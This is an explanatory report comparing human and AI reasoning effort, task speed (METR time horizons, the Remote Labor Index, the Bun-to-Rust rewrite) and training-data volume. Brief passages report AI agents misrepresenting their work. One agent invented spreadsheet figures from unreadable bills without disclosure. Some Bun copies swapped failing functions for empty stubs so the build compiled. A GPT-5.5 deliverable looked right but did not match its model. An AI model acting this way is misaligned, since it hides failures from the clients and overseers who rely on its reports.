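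Longer questions could produce such a correlation even if the reasoning had nothing in common, because they take people longer to read and might also lead models to write more. In Arthur's experiment, the time people took correlated at 0.67 with question length. If trace length correlated at 0.5 with question length, question length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33 (0.67 × 0.5) between human time and trace length. After Arthur controlled statistically for question length, the correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B.

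DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur told to think step by step, had the lowest correlation of the eight, 0.20, but its difference from DeepSeek-R1 could have been chance. Averaging many attempts raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Part of that gain presumably comes from removing noise in the model's attempts, since about 30 people had answered each question and their average was already fairly stable.

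The match does not extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented strings that look like words and found no general correspondence between human response times and the number of reasoning tokens, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more on the strings that took people longer. By contrast, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that people and models both put more effort into harder content moderation decisions, such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules. It does not claim that they reach those decisions by similar processes.

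People and models can also both spend more effort on the same problems but use that effort differently. Suppose people spend 25 seconds on an easy puzzle when they solve it and 20 when they fail, and 100 and 80 seconds on a hard one. A model writes 2,000 tokens when it solves the easy puzzle and 3,000 when it fails, and 6,000 and 9,000 on the hard one. People spend four times as long on the hard puzzle, and the model writes three times as much. But on each puzzle, people take longer when they succeed, while the model writes more when it fails.

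*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed data on ARC puzzles, including 4,091 attempts by people, and found that people work longer on attempts that succeed, while reasoning models work longer on attempts that fail. Comparing different puzzles would miss this, because both work longer on harder ones. Puzzles that took people longer also produced longer traces from the models, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But when people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts had the longer traces. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people.

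Wang suggests that people often give up when they see little prospect of progress, while models carry on. Some people did persist without success, however. The slowest quarter of failed human attempts involved a median of 79 changes to the grid, compared with 16 for the fastest quarter. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on a puzzle rather than one model's successful and failed attempts. The results were similar on a set of intuitive reasoning problems. They were mixed on a third task, about relations between objects, where each model made only five to eight errors.

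Critics have also questioned whether trace length measures effort. In an experiment described by Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-120B, but accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model wrote long traces even for 2 + 2, which could mean it had learned a wordy style. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is real but concerns how both systems respond to difficulty, not the algorithm they use.

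Hu and Wang ran their own test on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, using six tasks for which between 24 and 310 people had supplied solving times. The correlation with human time ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model and task, and hardly changed between the low, medium and high reasoning settings. The settings also made little difference to the length of most traces, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if a model actually thought for longer.

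Their arithmetic results better answer the objection that the models are merely wordy, because a model that was equally wordy about everything would not produce them. They compared easier sums with harder ones, such as adding two numbers and adding three, and the models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Having to carry a digit slowed people down when the sum was written in figures, but not detectably when it was written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern.

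How closely a model's reasoning matches people's also depends on its training. Developers often make a small reasoning model by training it to imitate the traces of a larger one. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which the larger models' traces had an average correlation of 0.64 with human solving times, compared with 0.34 for the imitators' traces. The imitators had learned the form of reasoning but had learned less well when to do more of it.

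Models and people therefore show moderately similar patterns of effort across different problems, but not across attempts at the same ARC puzzle. Most of the evidence, including the 2026 experiments, comes from models released in 2025. These studies need the full reasoning trace, so they can only use models that expose it.

### What a written trace leaves out

A model's written trace may not show the process that produced its answer, so it may not be comparable to what people say when they solve a problem aloud. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain mistakes or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the underlying computation is probably abstract and non-linguistic. Arthur cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as a written chain of reasoning on some tasks.

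Models can also solve problems without much of the trace. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model skipped its usual reasoning and instead made several short attempts at each problem, with software to check the proofs. It solved 36.4% of MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, compared with 34.8% for one attempt with full reasoning, and used about a quarter as many tokens. The model could therefore find many of the proofs without writing out its reasoning, but the reasoning may still have been useful, since several attempts give more chances to succeed than one.

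People's accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable, so a faulty trace does not make a model unlike a person. But this unreliability means that comparing a model's trace with a person's account is a poor test of whether the two reasoned in the same steps. The tone of a trace is also hard to interpret. Wang found that failed traces on ARC puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length. These words would suggest doubt in a person, but a model might have learned to write them where people do.

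Researchers can study a model's inner steps more directly by changing activity inside the network. Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, which pass information from one token to another in a language model. They ran the model on a statement such as "The painting is North of Ali", then replaced one head's activity with its activity on a slightly different statement and measured how much the model's preference between two possible answers shifted. A head was sensitive to content if changing "painting" to "mountain" had a large effect, and to the abstract relation if changing "North" to "South" did.

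Studdiford and Lupyan found that gemma-4-12b has some attention heads that are sensitive to content and others that are sensitive to abstract relations. When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to abstract relations did less damage than switching off heads at random. The top 15 models in their study showed the same overall pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models give human-like answers because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching too.

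The conclusion about the models is better supported than the one about people. Human answers to these questions depended strongly on content, so removing a model's content-sensitive parts should make it resemble people less, however people reason. Researchers cannot disable the corresponding parts of a human brain to check. Studdiford and Lupyan also could not look inside the most accurate models, which may rely more on abstract rules or may simply have learned better patterns.

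Brain research suggests at least one difference in how people and language models are organised. Arthur describes evidence that people use one network of brain areas for language and another for mathematics and unfamiliar problems. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still reason logically. A language model learns both language and reasoning from text and carries them out in a single network. That network could still contain specialised parts, so this difference does not rule out that models and people reason through similar steps. Whether they do is still mostly untested, though some evidence suggests that both rely on content in everyday problems.

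### ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game

Most of the problems above resemble text that could have been in a model's training data. The ARC-AGI series is meant to avoid this by testing whether a system can learn something new. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-1 consists of the coloured-grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small turn-based games without instructions.

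The player has to act, watch what changes, infer the goal and then plan a way to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player extends, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, but the player has to discover what it is.

About 500 members of the public tried the games before the benchmark's launch. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. People can solve all the environments, though not necessarily every person solved every one. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving out people who failed probably makes this baseline harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried.

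In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to stay within the model's length limit. The two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large when the setting is the same.

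| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more at the "none" reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the maximum setting with the Standard harness. Keeping earlier work made far more difference than extra reasoning. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar effect. It solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

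The Standard score therefore measures both how well a model works out a game and how well it decides what to write down about it. The Provider Adapter score depends much less on note-taking. The Provider Adapter setup is closer to the human test in one respect, because a person does not forget her reasoning after every move. The Standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

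With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. It had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency, because a system might solve a game only after much more trial and error.

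Counting actions does not measure the thinking between them. A model that considers hundreds of possible moves before making one still uses only one action, so a low count could come from careful planning as well as from learning the rules quickly. The result is good evidence that Astra needs little experience with a new game, but it does not show that the model learns as people do.

Astra kept notes on positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand of its own, more like algebra than ordinary sentences. These notes give some evidence of its approach, and better evidence than a typical reasoning trace, because with the Standard harness the model depended on them in later turns. They do not show how it worked out the rules. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to find routes through the maze, fight guards and predict patrols. The human participants had no such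 tools, so that run tests the model and its software together.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people learn has none of these. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on each game, attempting about nine in 90 minutes, so the benchmark cannot show whether a system could learn a skill that takes a person months of practice.

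## Timed work: how much faster AI systems finish whole tasks

Counts of tokens and game moves help researchers compare how people and models respond to difficulty, but people waiting for work want to know how long it will take. Results from timing whole tasks vary widely, partly because "speed" can mean several things.

### Five measures of speed

*Response delay* is the time between a request and the start of the reply. *Throughput* is how many words or tokens a system reads or writes per second. The *number of copies* is how many instances of a model work at the same time. *Task time* runs from the start of a job to a finished product of a stated quality. *Calendar time* runs until somebody has the result they wanted, and includes nights, weekends and time spent waiting for other people.

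Suppose a company needs a 90,000-word contract translated, which would take a translator working alone 40 days. Ten copies of a program, each writing 75 words a second, could draft the translation in two minutes. A bilingual lawyer then spends two days correcting the draft, and the other party takes 21 days to sign. The program drafts the text many thousands of times faster than the translator, but the corrected contract is ready only 20 times sooner. The signed contract arrives after 23 days instead of 61, which is less than three times as fast, and doubling the program's speed would save only one more minute.

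### Reading a million tokens

AI's advantage in reading can be estimated from the time a person would need to read a million tokens, which is about 800,000 words at four characters per token and five per word. At 250 words a minute, this would take 53 hours, or nearly seven eight-hour working days. Zheng and Meister collected faster reading rates, of 28 to 45 bits per second. If each character carries one bit, those rates equal 340 to 540 words a minute, and the reader would finish in 25 to 40 hours.

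*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Over 11 days, the copies together took in 5.9 billion tokens of new input, an average of about 6,200 a second. The group read a million tokens every 2.7 minutes, roughly 1,200 times as fast as a person who reads 250 words a minute.

About 64 copies worked at once at the busiest times. Dividing the group's speed by 64 gives 97 tokens a second per copy, so one copy would need just under three hours for a million tokens. That is only about 19 times as fast as the same reader, so most of the group's advantage came from having many copies.

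The rate of 97 tokens a second understates how fast a copy can read, because the 11 days include time spent writing, running tests and waiting for a slow disk. But the total also counts a file again each time another copy reads it, and much of the material was program code, which people don't read as fast as a novel. The rate also doesn't measure how well the model used what it read. A person with a specific question would search the material and skip most of it, so the reading comparison exaggerates the time a model saves on many jobs.

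### People and agents on the same jobs

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelance professionals with four AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them carry out a job over many steps. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands built on different models. The 16 tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records and designing a company logo. Three freelancers and all four agents attempted each task, and the freelancers could use any software they liked. Programs then checked how many stages of the work were correct.

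On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The OpenHands agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on the model, while the freelancers charged an average of $24.79.

However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. The time comparison includes only successful work, which prevents an agent from looking fast because it gave up early but also selects jobs that suit agents. Wang and colleagues also report that agents took 96.4% fewer actions. This figure is less informative because their recording software could count a short typed phrase as one action for a person and a whole file as one action for an agent.

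Some of the failures would have been hard to notice. One agent that could not read scanned bills invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A client would have to compare the spreadsheet with the bills to find out, which would take much of the time the agent had saved.

The freelancers' use of AI gives some idea of how much time checking and fixing its work can take. Those who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who relied on it for the entire task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug what it produced. The 17.7% figure is weak evidence. About a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI, and only a quarter of those relied on it for the whole task, so the figure comes from about three people. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those who delegated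 everything may have had less expertise.

The agents in this study are from 2025, so their success rates are out of date. The time ratio may also have risen or fallen, because newer agents make fewer mistakes but often spend longer reasoning.

The amount of time allowed can also determine who does better. In 2024 the research organisation METR tested this with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. Given two hours each, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents were mainly quicker to reach a modest result, so a two-hour test alone would have made them look like better researchers. Later agents make better use of long sessions, so the point at which experts overtake them has probably moved, but a comparison at a single deadline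 can still mislead.

### Speed and breadth across occupations

Sixteen tasks is a small sample for judging breadth. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They concluded that the best models were approaching experts in work quality, and that models with human oversight could potentially do these tasks faster and more cheaply than unaided experts. All of them worked for OpenAI, which sells such models, so the claim about speed needs independent confirmation. OpenAI has made that easier by releasing 220 of the tasks.

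*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of the same name. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. The test uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the projects, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI reports that the median project took 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

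The best agent automated 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of 10 November 2026 with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*. The scores partly depend on how much the testers spend. In July they allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models, because Fable 5 cost more per token and would otherwise have reached the spending limit on more projects.

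These scores are strong evidence of growing breadth but provide little evidence about speed. An agent has up to 24 hours for each project, and a project counts the same toward the automation rate whether the agent finishes it in ten minutes or 23 hours. An agent that used all 24 hours would save no time on a project that takes a freelancer 11.5 hours. The Center for AI Safety reports that models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. But they failed at other jobs that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

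Whether a client saves time also depends on how often the work is good enough. Suppose a freelancer gives each project to an AI system first, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole job herself if it fails. If the job takes her *h* hours, checking takes *c* hours and the system succeeds with probability *w*, her average working time is

c + (1 − w) × h

For a project of 11.5 hours and a success rate of 2.5%, her expected time is 12.2 hours, so she would have been better off working alone. At a success rate of 41.3%, it is 7.8 hours, a saving of about a third. That makes her about 1.5 times as fast, even if the system takes no time. The calculation assumes that she can use nothing from a failed attempt, which is too pessimistic for some jobs. It may also be too optimistic about checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human judges on older models,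 but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the three-dimensional model to see that it did not match the picture.

These gains seem to be spread across many fields. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. They included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding does not extend to physical work.

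Most jobs are also more than a series of separate tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could automate a whole profession. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own regular work, such as planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it expects of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later test, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee. Somebody still has to find and repair the parts that fell short, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of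 the work is finished.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that combines AI performance with human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published in March 2025, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

Skilled programmers and researchers do the tasks under the same instructions as the AI agents, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that average time.

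METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The hours are often mistaken for the time a model can work or the time it needs. If a model with a 12-hour horizon works five times as fast as a person, it would finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in about 2.4 hours, when it succeeds. Another model might run for a day and still fail most tasks that take a person one hour.

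For a task that takes a person *t* hours, one can write the predicted chance of success as

P = 1 / [1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>]

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These imply a *b* of about 0.6. The model would then have a 56% chance on an eight-hour task and a 33% chance on one that takes a 40-hour week. Someone who needs reliable work should pay more attention to the 70 minutes than to the 12 hours.

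The prediction averages over different tasks. According to METR, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

The horizons are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few harder ones to find its limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis,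 so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

Equal ratios of human time also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On the Remote Labor Index, models do not become less successful as projects take people longer, so the time-horizon method doesn't work there.

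METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs can score them automatically. The people who set the human times were new to the projects, so an employee who already knows the code may finish a two-hour task much faster. OpenAI's figures for its own research work are lower than the METR results might suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

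Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can handle in real work. The gap is real, but the two measures define success and human time differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the models. OpenAI also estimated its figures itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

METR released a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. For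 example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Eleven days in May

The Bun project shows what a deployed system can do on a very large job. The original program had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner, who created Bun, ran about 50 automated workflows from 3 to 14 May 2026. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote or corrected code, two others looked for faults, and another applied their suggestions. Sumner supervised the process, read parts of the results, and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

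| Measure of speed | Result for the Bun project |
|---|---|
| Response delay | Not reported |
| Throughput | About 6,200 tokens read and 730 written per second, across all copies |
| Number of copies | About 64 at the busiest times |
| Task time | 11 days until the new version passed all of Bun's tests |
| Calendar time | 45 days until a widely used product, Claude Code, included it |

Writing the first draft of the code took very little of this time. The project's log shows about 760,000 added lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May, but none of the code worked at first. Most of the remaining ten days went to getting it to compile and pass the tests, including fixing about 16,000 compiler errors. If Claude had written the first draft instantly, the project would have finished only about nine hours sooner.

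Running many copies created extra work. Some interfered with one another's changes within minutes, until Sumner banned the commands that caused this. Others replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. A single slow search could also freeze the disk for minutes and delay every copy.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which would make the project about 33 times as fast in calendar terms. It cost roughly $165,000 at the model's listed price. But no such team did the work, so the human side of the comparison is a guess. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before release. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that the new version is in use, since he found it in his own copy of Claude Code in July, before Bun had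 made it a standard release. By then, Sumner had counted 19 errors that the translation introduced, all since fixed.

The job also suited AI unusually well because it came with two things a new product lacks: an old program that specified what the new one had to do, and more than a million automatic checks of whether it did. Companies have little reason to publicise projects that fail, so we can't infer from one success how often similar attempts would work or what the average speedup would be.

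Anthropic has also reported about 30,000 agents running at once. This shows that a company can run far more copies of an AI system than it could hire people for a single job, but not how many of the agents were doing useful work or how much sooner the work was finished. Researchers have to measure finished products to find that out. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

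### Why whole projects speed up less

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, explains much of this gap. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of experiments, meetings and deliveries. If the thinking runs 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 days, so the project lasts 20.8 days and is about 4.8 times as fast. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster would make the project only 4.98 times as fast, and no increase in thinking speed could take it past five, because the other 20 days remain.

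Amdahl's law could also explain the results of the study of software developers, in which coding activity rose by 180%, to 2.8 times the baseline, and releases rose by 30%, to 1.3 times the baseline. The law would produce this difference if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. That is plausible but not proven, because developers may also have written more code that was unnecessary or that they later abandoned.

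A similar difference appears at Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If both numbers measured speed accurately, AI would be accelerating about 52% of the work.

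Neither number is that precise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls and one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

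Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, so it can overestimate or underestimate the speedup. If checking the AI's work added ten days to the 100-day project, the project would take 30.8 days, making it only 3.2 times as fast. But a company might also automate some of the experiments or drop a meeting. If AI could speed up 95% of the project by a factor of 100, the whole project would be nearly 17 times as fast. Making the thinking itself ten times faster again would gain far less.

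## Learning data: how much people and models learn from

An AI system can draft a contract in seconds partly because it was trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may not have learned from more data overall than a person has, because people also learn from what they see, hear and touch.

### Training, context and look-up

An AI system can answer a question using its training data, the material in its context window, or a search tool. Similarly, a lawyer asked about a statute may remember it, have it open on the desk, or go and find it.

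Training data shapes a model's weights as experience shapes a person's memory, and neither models nor people retain everything they are exposed to. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5, without internet access, made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts. Much of that information was presumably in its training data. Anthropic's Claude models made up answers far less often, though still more often than people.

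The closest human counterpart to the context window is working memory, plus any documents the person has at hand. Google's Gemini models have accepted about a million tokens since 2024, while a person can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind. The models' advantage is largest for text. On MindCube, a test of memory for spatial layouts, GPT-5 scored 59.7% in 2025, which Khoja and Hiscott say was still below the human average.

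People and AI systems can look up much of the same material, since both can search the internet. The main advantage of AI systems is that they read the results faster. People often have sources that AI systems lack, such as a colleague in the next office or a filing cabinet.

The largest measured difference is therefore in training, where researchers can compare the two in words or in bits.

### Counting in words

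By a common estimate, a child hears 100 million words and a large language model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported for its Llama 3 models in 2024. At 0.8 words per token, that is 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times as many as the child hears. Counting each token as a word would overstate the ratio as 150,000.

Some newer models were trained on more text. In 2025, Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to about 290,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish training token counts for their leading models, so the largest current training sets may be even bigger.

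Estimates of children's input are also uncertain. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates it at 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. At a million words a month, a child would reach 100 million at about age eight. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites 2 to 7 million words a year, so reaching 100 million would take 14 to 50 years.

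Xie and Alanwar give a range of 30 million to 400 million for the number of words a person encounters by the age of 20. The model's 12 trillion words are 30,000 to 400,000 times as many. The usual figure of 150,000 times is within that range, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Counting in bits

Counting in bits reverses the result. Twenty years at 16 waking hours a day is about 420 million seconds. If the senses take in a billion bits per second, a 20-year-old has received 4.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits. Without compression, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so 15 trillion tokens come to 2.55 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. The person has therefore received about 1,650 times as much data as a model trained on those tokens.

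This ratio depends heavily on where one measures the input. The figure of a billion bits comes mainly from the light-sensitive cells in the eye, whose signals pass through further layers of cells before reaching the brain. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of only about 10 million bits per second for the output of a human retina. Adding older estimates for the other senses brings the total to about 11 million, which reduces the person's advantage to about 18 times.

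One could also count only the 10 bits per second that a person processes in deliberate tasks such as typing, and count the training text in the same way, at about four bits per token. By this count, the person gets 4.2 billion bits in 20 years and the model gets 60 trillion, about 14,000 times as much.

The amount of raw sensory input overstates how much a person can learn from it, because so much of it repeats. At the highest rate, a baby who spends half an hour in a high chair receives 1.8 trillion bits, as many as in about 100 billion tokens of text, but most of those bits repeat information about the same kitchen.

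Counting words has the opposite problem, because other people have already done much of the work of turning experience into text. The sentence "death cap mushrooms are poisonous" takes a few dozen bytes and conveys a fact that is dangerous to learn by experience. Xie and Alanwar describe language as a form of compression. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The compression loses detail. For example, people born blind learn a good deal from language about what animals look like, but they learn least about colour.

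So neither ratio can show how efficiently people or models learn. Researchers can get better evidence by training a model on roughly as much data as a child receives and testing what it learns.

### BabyLM: a childhood's worth of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a competition to build the best language model from a limited amount of text, up to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for the fourth edition, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers supply 100 million words of text, including 28.4 million from transcribed conversations with children. The rest comes from children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversations and a simplified version of Wikipedia. Entrants can also choose their own text.

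Since 2025, a model has been allowed about ten passes through its text, so one in the Strict track can process up to a billion words, counting repeats.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model scores a point if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would earn 50%. Small models do surprisingly well on such tests. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first edition beat Llama 2, which was trained on vastly more data, in the challenge's evaluation. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They still fell short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

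Progress between editions has been uneven. In the 2025 Strict track, the winner for language tasks scored 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by the organisers' best baseline, which was based on a 2024 winner.

Results from the 2026 Strict-Small track show a clear difference between how models perform on grammar and on knowledge of the world. The table includes two of the organisers' baselines and models from two entrants' papers, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). EWoK tests basic knowledge of physical and social situations, and guessing would again score 50%.

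| Model, with at most 10 million words of text | BLiMP (grammar) | EWoK (world knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 65.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-BERT baseline | 71.7% | 49.5% |
| *Looped GPT-BERT* | 71.2% | 49.1% |
| *Relational Attention* (NextLat model) | 72.3% | 52.9% |

The last model ranked eighth of 127 entries on BLiMP and sixth on EWoK when its developers wrote their paper. Even among models trained on 100 million words, the best EWoK score on the Strict leaderboard was then only 59.5%. Models can evidently learn many grammatical patterns from about as many words as a child encounters, but they learn little about the world those words describe.

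Charpentier and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

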